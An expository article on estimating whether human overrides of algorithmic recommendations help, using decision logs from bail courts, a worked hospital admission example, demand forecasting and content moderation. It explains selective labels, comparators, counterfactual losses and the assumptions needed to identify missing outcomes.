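# Estimating the value of human overrides of algorithms from logged decisions

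## Decision logs, overrides and missing outcomes

Courts, hospitals, lenders and child protection agencies use algorithms that score each case and recommend a decision, which a person can then follow or override. A judge or a doctor may know something relevant that the algorithm does not take into account, but people are also inconsistent and biased, which is often why the organisation wanted an algorithm. An organisation that wants to know whether overrides make decisions better or worse will usually turn first to the records it already has. Statisticians and economists have developed several ways to estimate this from such records, all of which have to deal with the fact that the decision often determines which outcomes are observed.

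A decision log has one entry per case. Each entry gives the features used to compute the score (such as a patient's age or a defendant's prior arrests), the score, the recommendation, the reviewer, the final decision and, for some cases, an outcome. The reviewer is the person who sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation, whatever the reason.

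Bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial, is a well-documented example. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest and pending charges, converts the totals to scores from 1 to 6, and recommends detention for defendants with the top score for risk of a new arrest. The log records these inputs, the recommendation, the judge, and whether the defendant was released before trial. For released defendants, it also records whether they missed a court date or were arrested again before the case ended, either of which the study counts as misconduct. The researchers also collected the reports available to the judges, which contain details the algorithm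 ignores, such as a full description of the charges, an out-of-state address, or a pretrial officer's note that the defendant seemed a threat to the community. Without those reports, an analyst could not tell a judge who acted on the officer's note from one who acted on a hunch.

It takes some work to identify overrides, because judges in this city could release a defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions, set money bail, or detain outright. Angelova and colleagues count everyone who got out before trial as released, including those who paid bail, and everyone else as detained, including those who did not pay. Some "overrides" towards detention may therefore be cases in which the judge set bail that the defendant could not afford. The researchers also sensibly dropped 2,144 cases in which a hold on the defendant would have prevented release whatever the judge decided.

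The most important distinction in the subject is the direction of the override. In a restrictive override, the reviewer intervenes (detains, admits, refuses) when the algorithm recommended not to, and in a permissive override, the reviewer does not intervene (releases, discharges, approves) when the algorithm recommended intervening. The bail judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of all cases. They made 3,784 restrictive overrides, 12% of the cases in which the algorithm recommended release, and 3,142 permissive ones, 54% of the cases in which it recommended detention. Some courts depart from recommendations more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a trial in which judges followed the recommendations of another pretrial risk tool only 70% of the time.

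### Potential outcomes and selective labels

Whether an override helped depends on what would have happened without it. Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes, which are the outcomes a case would have under each possible decision, whether or not anyone took that decision. Case $i$ has outcome $Y_i(0)$ without the intervention (the defendant goes free, the patient goes home, the borrower gets the loan) and outcome $Y_i(1)$ with the intervention. Nobody can observe more than one of the two. Override value is the expected loss under the comparison decision minus the expected loss under the reviewer's decision, so a positive number means that the override helped. The simplest comparison decision is the algorithm's recommendation, but others are possible.

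This notation relies on an assumption that D'Amour (2025) states in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on a statistical framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The outcome of a case must depend only on the decision applied to it, not on how that decision was reached or on what happened in other cases. A discharge, for example, must have the same effect on the patient whether a doctor or an algorithm chose it. The condition about other cases could easily fail in a crowded hospital, where one patient's admission may take the bed that another needed.

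In bail decisions, one of the two potential outcomes is always known. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence in the city, so $Y_i(1)$ is zero for everyone. Only $Y_i(0)$, the misconduct that would follow release, is uncertain, and the log records it only for defendants whom a judge released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and four co-authors, named this situation. Labels (the machine-learning word for recorded outcomes) are selective when the decision determines whether anyone observes the relevant outcome.

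The formal statement is short. Let $Y^*$ be the outcome that would follow non-intervention, and let $D$ equal 1 if the reviewer did not intervene and 0 if the reviewer did. What the log contains is

$$Y = D \times Y^*.$$

Angelova and colleagues use this form for bail, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses it for the general problem, adding the complication that whoever sets $D$ may see things that the recorded features leave out. The product hides a trap for anyone who opens the data file without thinking about where it came from. A zero next to a released defendant means that he turned up to court and stayed out of trouble. A zero next to a detained defendant carries no information about $Y^*$ at all. (Real files are messier still: 1.4% of the detained defendants in the bail data have misconduct on record, which the researchers put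 down to probable coding errors.)

Lending works the same way. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a microlending company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers. The company had repayment data for every loan that an officer had approved. He could therefore check whether the borrower defaulted when an officer had approved a loan the model would have refused, but not when an officer had refused a loan the model would have approved, because that loan was never made. The officers had not seen the model's predictions, so these were disagreements and not yet overrides, but the outcome is missing in the same way when an officer overrides a model to refuse a loan.

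D'Amour also notes who bears each kind of mistake. A loan that goes bad costs the lender money it can count. Refusing someone who would have repaid mostly hurts the applicant, and nobody can count those mistakes. An organisation that learns only from its visible failures therefore tends to learn about its own losses.

Treating $Y_i(1)$ as known is convenient but leaves out what the intervention does to the person subjected to it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that much of the policy argument over cash bail concerns these effects, namely whether bail punishes the poor or deters them from later offences. An analysis that only records "no misconduct" for every detained defendant cannot address that argument. The harm of intervening has to be included in the calculation as a separate loss.

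### A hospital log

Suppose a hospital's algorithm scores 10,000 emergency patients and recommends discharging or admitting each one, and a doctor makes the final decision. The event of interest is a serious relapse within 30 days of discharge. Admitted patients count as having no event, just as detained defendants count as having no misconduct. The algorithm recommends discharge for the 6,000 patients with low scores and the 2,000 with middle scores, and admission for the 2,000 with high scores.

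| Score | Recommendation | Doctor's decision | Patients | Relapses seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Discharge | Discharge | 5,700 | 57 (1%) |
| Low | Discharge | Admit (restrictive override) | 300 | Relapse if discharged: unknown |
| Middle | Discharge | Discharge | 1,500 | 87 (5.8%) |
| Middle | Discharge | Admit (restrictive override) | 500 | Relapse if discharged: unknown |
| High | Admit | Discharge (permissive override) | 500 | 40 (8%) |
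| High | Admit | Admit | 1,500 | Relapse if discharged: unknown |

Doctors overrode the algorithm 1,300 times, 800 times restrictively and 500 times permissively. Of the 7,200 patients they discharged as recommended, 144 (2%) relapsed, compared with 40 (8%) of the 500 they discharged against the recommendation.

The two percentages describe different patients, so the fourfold difference between them doesn't show that overrides harm patients. The 2% comes from patients the algorithm had scored as safer. Among patients whose doctors followed the algorithm's advice, relapse already rises from 1% at low scores to 5.8% at middle scores, so we should expect a somewhat higher rate among high-score patients, however good their doctors are. A hospital manager therefore can't conclude from these percentages alone that doctors should stop overruling the algorithm.

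Override value compares what happened to these 500 patients with what would have happened if the doctors had followed the recommendation. All 500 would have gone to a ward and, by the convention above, none would have relapsed. The permissive overrides therefore caused 40 relapses and prevented 500 admissions. They were harmful overall if one relapse does more harm than 12.5 admissions, and helpful if it does less. The 2% isn't used in this calculation, so the result would be the same if it were 0.5% or 7%.

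The percentages also don't show whether the doctors picked the right 500 patients to send home. That depends on how many of the 1,500 high-score patients they admitted would have relapsed if discharged. The log is equally consistent with rates of 24%, 8% and 4%. At 24%, the doctors sent home the safer quarter of a dangerous group. At 8%, they did no better than choosing at random, and at 4%, they sent home the wrong patients.

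The same comparison can mislead in the bail data. Misconduct followed 29% of the permissive overrides and 14% of the releases that the algorithm had recommended, but Angelova and colleagues document that the two groups of defendants had little in common. Those released against the recommendation had 17.9 prior arrests on average, compared with 7.0 for the others, and 91% of them were already on pretrial release in an earlier case, compared with 20%. The judges were also selective about which defendants they released against the recommendation. Of those they released, 46% were on parole or probation, compared with 65% of those they detained. The detained defendants would therefore likely have had a misconduct rate above 29% if released, but we can't be sure from their recorded features, because the judges also knew things that the algorithm did not use.

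Restrictive overrides are even harder to evaluate. All 800 patients whom doctors admitted against the recommendation have a zero in the outcome column. Those zeros don't show whether the admissions prevented harm or were pointless, though people can read them as proof of either. The relevant number is how many of the 800 would have relapsed at home, which even a carefully kept log could not record. A hospital that investigates each of its 184 recorded relapses will trace 40 to a permissive override and none to a restrictive one, however many of the 800 admissions were unnecessary.

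Missing outcomes also distort the figures that look complete. The 5.8% in the table is the relapse risk of middle-score patients whom a doctor chose to send home, not of all middle-score patients. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, the chance of the event given the features and the human decision, but its users want $P(Y=1 \mid X)$. This can affect the algorithm as well as its evaluation. The city in the bail study tested its risk tool on defendants whom its own courts had released, so earlier judges' decisions partly determined what the tool's designers could learn.

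Angelova and colleagues write the resulting error as an equation. Let $M_j$ be the misconduct rate among the defendants whom judge $j$ releases, and $M_s$ the rate that would result from releasing everyone whose score $a$ is at or below a cutoff $s$. An analyst who uses only the observed outcomes computes the left-hand side of

$$E[Y^* \mid D_j=1] - E[Y^* \mid D=1, a \le s] = (M_j - M_s) + \left(E[Y^* \mid a \le s] - E[Y^* \mid D=1, a \le s]\right).$$

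The first bracket on the right is the comparison the analyst wants. The second is selection bias, the average risk of everyone below the cutoff minus the average risk of those below it whom judges released. It is zero only if release decisions were unrelated to risk, which is unlikely because judges are supposed to consider risk. In the hospital, the corresponding gap is between the relapse rate that all 8,000 patients recommended for discharge would have had at home and the 2% observed in the 7,200 who were discharged. If 100 of the 800 admitted patients would have relapsed at home, the true rate for the 8,000 is 3.05%, about one percentage point above the observed rate. The algorithm then looks safer than it is, because doctors admitted some of the patients it wrongly recommended for discharge, so those errors don't appear in the observed rate.

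Computer scientists call the general task off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the results of one policy from data produced under another. A policy is any rule, human or automatic, that maps cases to decisions. In *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) study this task for online advertising. Each log entry records the circumstances, the advertisement the company chose and the revenue it earned, but not what any other advertisement would have earned.

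In the hospital, the doctors' policy produced the data, and an obvious policy to evaluate is following every recommendation. That policy would have admitted 2,000 patients, while the doctors admitted 2,300. It would have led to the same 144 relapses among the 7,200 patients whom doctors discharged as recommended, none among the 2,000 admitted, and some number $m$ among the 800 whom doctors admitted against the recommendation. Under the doctors' policy, 184 patients relapsed. Taken together, the doctors' overrides therefore used 300 extra admissions and prevented $m - 40$ relapses. The log contains every quantity in this calculation except $m$.

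## What an override is compared with

Suppose the hospital learned that the missing number $m$ was 32, meaning that 32 of the 800 patients whom doctors admitted against the recommendation would have relapsed if sent home. (This assumes that they would have relapsed as often as the discharged patients with the same score, which gives 3 of the 300 with low scores and 29 of the 500 with middle scores.) The manager still couldn't say whether the overrides helped, because override value is the difference between two losses and the doctors' results give only one. The other depends on the comparator, the alternative way of making decisions with which the manager compares the overrides.

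### Five comparators

Let $A_i$ be the recommendation in case $i$ and $H_i$ the reviewer's decision, with 1 for intervening and 0 for not. (In the notation of the selective labels formula, $H_i = 1 - D_i$.) Let $\ell_i(d)$ be the loss that follows decision $d$ in that case.

The obvious comparator is the recommendation, carried out on the same cases:

$$V_{\text{rec}} = E[\ell_i(A_i) - \ell_i(H_i)].$$

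A second possibility is to let the algorithm choose the cases but make it intervene as often as the reviewer did. With $a_i$ for the score, the analyst looks for the cutoff $s$ that gives the reviewer's intervention rate:

$$V_{\text{rate}} = E[\ell_i(A_i^s) - \ell_i(H_i)], \quad A_i^s = 1[a_i > s], \quad P(a_i > s) = P(H_i = 1).$$

One can also ask whether the reviewer did better than chance. Let $R_i$ be the decision in a system where a lottery reverses recommendations of each kind as often as the reviewer did, and takes no account of anything else about the case:

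$$V_{\text{rand}} = E[\ell_i(R_i) - \ell_i(H_i)], \quad P(R_i \neq A_i \mid A_i = k) = P(H_i \neq A_i \mid A_i = k), \quad k = 0, 1.$$

The fourth comparator is the same reviewer deciding without the recommendation. If $H_i^0$ is that unaided decision,

$$V_{\text{unaided}} = E[\ell_i(H_i^0) - \ell_i(H_i)].$$

This is the value of showing people the recommendation, and it can be positive even when every override is a mistake. *Man and machine* makes the converse point that a tool can predict better than judges do and still not improve their decisions when they receive it as advice. A log in which every reviewer saw every recommendation has no record of $H_i^0$. Observing it requires a trial that withholds the recommendation in some cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial from Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge's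 bail decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge did not see it and in 24.5% when the judge did, so some of the agreement in an ordinary log probably comes from reviewers who changed their minds.

Finally, the organisation could forbid overrides altogether. With a superscript $F$ for recommendations and losses under the ban,

$$V_{\text{ban}} = E[\ell_i^F(A_i^F)] - E[\ell_i(H_i)].$$

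This can differ from the recommendation comparator because $A_i^F$ need not equal $A_i$. Designers who expect doctors to catch mistakes can choose a looser cutoff than designers who know that nobody will check. Staff may adapt too. A doctor who can't overrule the algorithm may record a symptom as more severe to get the recommendation she wants, and a pretrial officer has little reason to write careful notes for a judge who can't act on them. $V_{\text{rec}}$ holds the algorithm's design and the staff's behavior fixed, which is reasonable for valuing last year's overrides but risky for predicting the effect of a ban.

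### Why agreements cancel

In any case where reviewer and algorithm agree, $\ell_i(A_i)$ and $\ell_i(H_i)$ are the same number. The recommendation comparison therefore reduces to the disagreements:

$$V_{\text{rec}} = E\big[(\ell_i(A_i) - \ell_i(H_i)) \, 1[A_i \neq H_i]\big].$$

To put this in terms of the hospital, count a relapse as a loss of 1 and an admission as a loss of $c$, and keep the convention that admitted patients don't relapse. Then, with $Y^*$ for relapse after discharge,

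$$V_{\text{rec}} = P(A=0, H=1)\,\big(E[Y^* \mid A=0, H=1] - c\big) + P(A=1, H=0)\,\big(c - E[Y^* \mid A=1, H=0]\big).$$

The first term covers restrictive overrides, which prevent relapses and use beds, and the second covers permissive overrides, which do the reverse. Summed over the hospital's 10,000 patients, the total is

$$(32 - 800c) + (500c - 40) = -8 - 300c.$$

The 144 relapses among patients whom doctors discharged as recommended appear on both sides of the comparison, so they cancel. The outcomes of the 1,500 high-score patients whom doctors admitted as recommended also cancel, so the comparison doesn't depend on how those patients would have fared at home, which is unknown. This assumes, as before, that each patient's outcome depends only on the decision in that patient's own case.

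Cases where the doctor and the algorithm agree don't cancel in the same way for the other comparators. Tightening the algorithm's cutoff to match the doctors' admission rate means admitting some middle-score patients whom both the doctors and the original algorithm would send home, so those patients now affect the comparison. The comparison with unaided doctors also counts cases where a doctor agreed with the recommendation only because she had seen it.

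### Different verdicts on the same doctors

The doctors discharged 7,700 patients, of whom 184 relapsed. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have discharged 8,000, of whom 176 would have relapsed (the 144 plus the supposed 32). Their overrides therefore led to 300 more admissions and 8 more relapses. Since $-8 - 300c$ is negative for any $c$ of zero or more, the overrides as a whole did harm, however the hospital weighs relapses against beds.

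The gap is wider if the algorithm discharges patients at the same rate as the doctors. Its discharges would fall from 8,000 to 7,700, so it would admit 300 more patients. The riskiest patients it still discharges are those with middle scores, who relapse at a rate of 5.8%. Admitting 300 of them would avert about 17 relapses and leave about 159, which is 25 fewer than the doctors had.

The restrictive overrides look better when one takes them separately and asks who should have chosen the 800 extra patients to admit.

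| Who chooses the 800 | Relapses averted | Admissions per relapse averted |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery among the 8,000 recommended for discharge | 18 | 45 |
| The doctors | 32 | 25 |
| The score, riskiest patients first | 46 | 17 |

A doctor defending the right to override could truthfully report that she and her colleagues averted nearly twice as many relapses as they would have by choosing patients at random. The algorithm's vendor could also truthfully reply that the hospital would have averted 14 more relapses by giving the same beds to the patients with the highest remaining scores.

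The doctors beat the lottery because they drew 500 of their 800 patients from the middle-score group, which the score had already identified as riskier. A lottery that admitted 300 low-score and 500 middle-score patients would avert the same 32 relapses, so the doctors' advantage doesn't show that they knew anything beyond the score. "Better than random" can mean better than random among all patients, which a reviewer can achieve just by reading the score, or better than random among patients with equal scores, which requires additional information.

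For permissive overrides, even knowing $m$ is not enough to compare the doctors with chance. Doctors sent home 500 of the 2,000 high-score patients, and 40 of those 500 relapsed. A lottery that sent home the same number would produce 100 relapses if the 1,500 patients whom doctors admitted had a 24% risk at home, but only 25 if they had a 4% risk.

Comparing overrides with a ban on them could change the conclusion again, because the designers might respond to a ban by changing the recommendations. Suppose they recommended admission for everyone with a middle score. The hospital would then admit 4,000 patients and have 60 relapses, compared with 2,300 admissions and 184 relapses when doctors can override. Allowing overrides would be better than the ban if a relapse does less harm than about 14 admissions, even though the same overrides do worse than the current recommendations no matter how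 much harm a relapse does relative to an admission.

### Skill and leniency

Angelova and colleagues chose the same-rate comparator for the bail judges because a judge can depart from a recommendation for two quite different reasons. She may think that the city detains too many people, or she may think that this defendant is safer than his score suggests. In their model, judge $j$ ranks defendants by her own estimate of their risk and releases everyone up to some threshold. Let $M_j$ be the misconduct rate among the people she releases, and $s(j)$ the score cutoff at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants. The measure is

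$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}.$$

A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the score does but wants to detain more of them will override many recommendations to release. She still releases the same people the algorithm would at her release rate, so $\Delta_j$ is zero. It can differ from zero only if her ranking differs from the score's. $\Delta_j$ is negative if she is better than the algorithm at telling risky defendants from safe ones and positive if she is worse (the opposite sign from override value). For the hospital's doctors taken together, the figure is 2.39% minus 2.06%, about a third of a percentage point.

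Because the judge and the algorithm detain the same number of people, the harm from detention is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. Nobody has to decide how many detentions are worth preventing one missed court date, which is a large advantage because people in the field disagree about that.

However, the comparison has to be made separately for each reviewer. Suppose one doctor admits many patients and another admits few, both strictly in order of score. Each has a difference of zero. Pooling their patients would make both look unskilled, because the first doctor admits some patients who are at lower risk than some the second sends home. Angelova and colleagues therefore compute $\Delta_j$ for each judge and then average the results, weighting each judge by number of cases.

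They also compare judges with a weaker benchmark, a rule that releases each judge's usual share of defendants by lottery, without using the score. This rule has the same expected misconduct rate at every release rate. Most of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and many also did worse than the lottery.

The rate itself may be part of what the reviewer contributes, and a comparison that holds it fixed leaves that part out. Doctors might admit more patients than the algorithm recommends because they have noticed that its cutoff sends home too many of this hospital's patients. The same-rate comparison then assesses the algorithm at the doctors' higher admission rate, so it doesn't count their correction as a benefit of the overrides. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that judges made to follow the algorithm's ranking might settle on a different release rate from their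 current one.

One can see how much this matters by splitting the recommendation comparison in two. With $L$ for expected loss,

$$V_{\text{rec}} = (L_{A} - L_{A^s}) + (L_{A^s} - L_{H}).$$

The first bracket is the gain from moving the algorithm's cutoff to match the reviewer's rate, and the second is the same-rate comparison. For the hospital, the brackets are about $17 - 300c$ and $-25$. If a relapse does more harm than about 17 admissions, the first is positive, and the doctors were right that the hospital should admit more people, though they chose whom to admit less well than the algorithm would have at the same rate. Whether they deserve credit for admitting more people depends on who controls the cutoff. If the hospital can easily change it, 800 overrides aren't needed to raise the admission rate, and the same-rate comparison is the fairer test. If a statute or a vendor's contract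 fixes the cutoff, overriding may be the only way to correct it.

### Weights on relapses and admissions

The same-rate and lottery comparisons don't need a value for $c$, because both sides admit equally many patients. The other three do, unless one side has both fewer admissions and fewer relapses. $c$ can be thought of as an exchange rate between admissions and relapses. The restrictive overrides used 25 admissions for each relapse they averted, so they were worthwhile only if a relapse does more harm than 25 admissions. The permissive overrides, as calculated earlier, were worthwhile only if a relapse does less harm than 12.5 admissions. No exchange rate can justify both groups, and if a relapse does as much harm as between 12.5 and 25 admissions, neither group was worthwhile.

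These averages don't show that every doctor was wrong, and some overrides in each group will have been good. The cost of an admission may also vary. A bed is worth more when the ward is full, so a doctor who admits borderline patients on quiet nights and discharges them on busy ones could be right in both cases. An analyst who uses one value of $c$ for the whole year would miss this.

The recommendations themselves imply a weighting of relapses against admissions. Sending home patients with a 5.8% risk of relapse makes sense only if a relapse does less harm than about 17 admissions. *Man and machine* treats the choice of such a cutoff as a value judgement that data can't settle. A hospital that accepts its algorithm's cutoff has therefore already judged, perhaps without noticing, that its doctors' restrictive overrides did more harm than good on average.

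### Aims that the recorded outcome leaves out

Reviewers may also have a goal that the outcome column doesn't measure. Suppose 100 of the 800 patients had nobody to look after them at home, and admission spared each of them a fall or some other harm as bad as a relapse. The log would still show 800 admissions and 32 averted relapses. Including the missing benefit changes the value of all the overrides from $-8 - 300c$ to $92 - 300c$, which is positive if one relapse does more harm than about 3.3 admissions. In general, if intervening in case $i$ brings an unrecorded benefit $b_i$, the calculation omits $E[b_i(H_i - A_i)]$, the benefit that reviewers add with restrictive overrides minus the benefit they give up with permissive ones.

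The same-rate comparison doesn't solve the problem of reviewers pursuing other aims, because it measures skill only if they rank cases by the recorded risk. A judge who ranks defendants partly by something else will look unskilled even if she predicts misconduct perfectly. Angelova and colleagues reasonably answer that, in their setting, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, so a judge who pursues other aims is failing at her legal task. They concede, however, that they couldn't attribute that failure to poor prediction alone.

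Judges might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only violent arrests. They also repeated it with each offence weighted by an estimate of its cost to society, using the lowest available estimate for each type of offence. For offences against the person, for example, they used the cost of an assault rather than a murder. They also examined defendants separately by race, age, education and severity of charge. The broad result held each time, which makes it unlikely that different priorities explain most of it, though these checks can't rule out an aim that nobody measured.

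Sentencing is harder, since judges may legitimately weigh deterrence and retribution as well as the risk of reoffending, and Angelova and colleagues see similar difficulties in college admissions. Scoring overrides in those settings on a single recorded outcome would be wrong. But people can also use unrecorded aims to excuse any override, because they can always suppose an unmeasured benefit large enough to outweigh bad results. The argument is more credible when reviewers can name the aim, preferably before they see the results, and the organisation can start recording it.

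### Regret over needless interventions

The losses above depend on the decision and on what followed it. Many people would also consider it worse to detain someone who would have stayed out of trouble than someone who would have committed a crime, even though the records show a detention and no offence in both cases. A loss that reflects this difference depends on both potential outcomes, the one under detention and the one under release.

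*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) works this out for the choice between cash bail and release without it. Defendants can pay bail and go free, so an arrest is possible under either decision, which gives four types of defendants. "Safe" defendants would not be rearrested under either decision, and "hopeless" ones would be rearrested under both. "Preventable" defendants would be rearrested only without bail, and "backlash" defendants only with it. The paper's scheme assigns cash bail a loss in every case, plus a regret if the defendant would not have been rearrested without it. Imposing bail on a safe defendant is therefore worse than imposing it on a preventable one.

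In the hospital, the convention that admitted patients never relapse leaves only the safe and preventable types. Suppose the hospital sets aside the ordinary cost of a bed and charges a regret of $r$ for each needless admission. The loss for a patient is

$$rH(1 - Y^*) + (1 - H)Y^* = rH + (1 + r)(1 - H)Y^* - rY^*.$$

The last term is the same whatever the doctor decides, so it can't affect any comparison. The rest is an ordinary loss of $r$ for every admission and $1 + r$ for every relapse. The restrictive overrides averted 32 relapses and included 768 needless admissions, while the permissive ones caused 40 relapses and avoided 460 needless admissions. Counting these directly gives a total of $-8 - 308r$, the same as the ordinary loss gives.

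This holds more widely. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) calls a loss additive if it is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. It proves that with only two possible decisions, every additive loss ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss. Regret over needless admissions is then another way of arguing about the exchange rate, though it may be a more honest one, because it makes clear who is harmed.

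The weights can change the result of the comparison. Imai and colleagues compared bail decisions in Utah made with and without a risk tool, over a wide range of costs and regrets. Judges without the tool were harsher, so a higher cost of cash bail favoured the decisions made with it. A small regret over needless bail widened the range of weights at which the decisions made with the tool did better. Larger regrets had less effect, because their scheme also increases the penalty for releasing people whom bail would have kept from being rearrested.

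With three or more options, regret can make the choice between two of them depend on what would have happened under a third, which an ordinary loss can't do. Koch and Imai consider a judge who can release, supervise or detain someone. If detaining a person who would have been fine on release is more regrettable than supervising them, then the choice between supervision and detention depends partly on what would have happened under release.

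Gelman and Mikhaeil argued in 2025 that preferences over counterfactual outcomes violate the standard axioms of rational choice and could lead a person to accept a series of trades certain to leave them worse off. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that these preferences satisfy the axioms if they are defined over complete sets of potential outcomes, not just over what happened. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that a hospital ought to care about outcomes that never occurred. The hospital doesn't need to settle this question when it chooses between two options with an additive loss, because an ordinary loss would give the same ranking.

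The problem is harder when the loss depends on the combination of potential outcomes. Someone who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one needs to know how many patients a treatment kills, not only how many survive with and without it. If 50 of 100 patients would survive untreated and 60 would survive treated, the treatment may save 10 and kill none, or save 50 and kill 40. Even a perfect trial couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because no patient is both treated and left untreated. Koch and Imai show that, without further restrictions on the potential outcomes, the expected loss can be identified from the data only if the loss is additive, even when decisions are as good as random among similar cases.

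## When logs alone reveal the value of overrides

With an additive loss, the hospital lacks only one number, $m$, because it can't see what would have happened at home to the patients it admitted. Some organisations learn the truth about every case regardless of the decision, so they can estimate the value of overrides from their logs alone.

### Work in which the truth always comes out

Demand forecasting is a good example. A company's software forecasts next month's sales of each product, planners raise or lower some of the forecasts, and a month later the company knows what it sold. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. If $F_i^A$ is the software's forecast, $F_i^H$ the planners' forecast and $Y_i$ the actual figure, and the loss is the size of the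 error, then override value is

$$V_i = |F_i^A - Y_i| - |F_i^H - Y_i|.$$

The log contains all three numbers, so an analyst can do the subtraction for each product. In three of the four companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate, and downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

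*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that downward adjustments at the three manufacturers cut the mean error from 46.9% to 26.6% of actual sales, while upward adjustments raised it from 29.1% to 39.6%. The median error after upward adjustments fell slightly, which suggests that a minority of very bad ones raised the mean. At the fourth company, a retailer, downward adjustments cut the mean error from 40.9% to 28.5%. Repeating the latest sales figure would have given 24.5%, so the choice of comparator matters even when no outcome is missing.

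Even this log may miss some demand, because it records sales as the outcome and a product can run out. A planner who wrongly lowers a forecast may cause a shortage, and the resulting low sales make the forecast look accurate. This could make downward adjustments, the kind that did well in the study, look more accurate than they were.

The same subtraction works for systems that classify most cases automatically and pass the difficult ones to a person. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, use the example of an online platform that moderates hate speech this way. Suppose the platform also stores the model's own prediction $f_i$ for the posts it passes to a moderator, whose answer is $h_i$, and later learns the correct label $Y_i$. The effect of passing on post $i$ is

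$$\tau_i = 1[h_i = Y_i] - 1[f_i = Y_i],$$

which is 1 if only the moderator was right, $-1$ if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise. With a loss of 1 for each mistake, this is override value. If the platform didn't store those predictions, the analyst can compare only posts close to the cutoff for passing them on.

The correct label has to come from a source other than the moderator. If a platform treats its moderators' rulings as the truth, it will count every disagreement as a mistake by the model.

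### Four premises for the missing outcomes

Hospitals and courts have to estimate outcomes that nobody observed. For the 800 patients whom doctors admitted against the recommendation, the usual argument has four premises. Let $X_i$ be the logged features of case $i$ and, as before, let $Y_i^*$ indicate whether the patient would relapse if discharged.

1. The outcome depends only on the decision actually taken in that case: if $H_i = d$, then $Y_i = Y_i(d)$.
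2. Unconfoundedness: among cases alike in their logged features, the decision is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Here it is enough that $Y_i^* \perp H_i \mid X_i$.
3. Positivity: each decision under evaluation had some chance of occurring in every relevant kind of case. Here, $P(H_i = 0 \mid X_i = x) > 0$ for every $x$ found among the 800. This probability is called the propensity of discharge.
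4. The analyst can recompute the recommendation from the log: $A_i = g_v(X_i)$, where $g_v$ is the version of the algorithm in use at the time.

Together these give

$$E[Y^* \mid A=0, H=1] = E\big[E[Y^* \mid X, H=1] \,\big|\, A=0, H=1\big] = E\big[E[Y \mid X, H=0] \,\big|\, A=0, H=1\big].$$

The first step averages over the logged features, which also determine the recommendation. The next step replaces the unknown risk of admitted patients with the recorded relapse rate of discharged patients who have the same features. Unconfoundedness allows this replacement, and positivity ensures that such discharged patients exist. Together, these assumptions identify $m$, meaning that with unlimited data they would determine it exactly. If score group is the only logged feature, the calculation gives the 32 relapses that the manager assumed earlier.

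Each premise can fail, and the premise that outcomes depend only on the decision in the same case is doubtful wherever capacity is limited. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. They chose about 45% of reports both before and after the county introduced an algorithm, probably because the agency investigates as many reports as it has staff for. If so, a worker who overrides the algorithm to investigate one family leaves another family without an investigation. The value of the override should include what happens to that second family, which the premise leaves out.

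The same decision can also come in different versions. A doctor who hesitates over a discharge may arrange a phone call for the next day, which an automatic discharge would not include. The relapse rates in the log would then come from a safer kind of discharge than the automatic one being compared.

Recomputing a recommendation may not reproduce the one staff saw, because organisations overwrite their databases. In Allegheny County, the person listed as the alleged perpetrator may change as a case develops, so the same algorithm can give the same family a different score a year later. Staff may also run the algorithm more than once. In a 2024 research summary, the county's Department of Human Services reports that some workers reran it with slightly different data to work out how it calculated scores. A case can then have several recommendations, and a decision may override one but agree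 with another.

Positivity fails when a rule or a habit determines the decision. Call workers in Pennsylvania must send allegations of abuse for investigation (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*), so no log can contain abuse allegations that a worker screened out. An analyst could extrapolate from milder allegations, but the estimate would depend on a guess about how risk rises with severity. When workers almost always follow the algorithm, hardly any logged cases have the opposite decision either.

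### Information the log lacks

Unconfoundedness is the hardest premise to defend. A doctor who admits a patient against the recommendation usually has a reason. Perhaps the patient seemed confused, or his daughter mentioned that he had stopped taking his pills. If such reasons predict relapse and the log doesn't contain them, the 800 patients were at higher risk than discharged patients with the same scores, and the estimate of 32 is too low.

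For patients with features $x$, define

$$\delta(x) = E[Y^* \mid X=x, H=1] - E[Y^* \mid X=x, H=0].$$

Among patients with the same logged data $x$, $\delta(x)$ is the difference in risk between those the doctors kept in and those they sent home. It measures how well doctors use information that only they have, which is a large part of the case for letting them override the algorithm. Under unconfoundedness, $\delta(x)$ is zero for every $x$.

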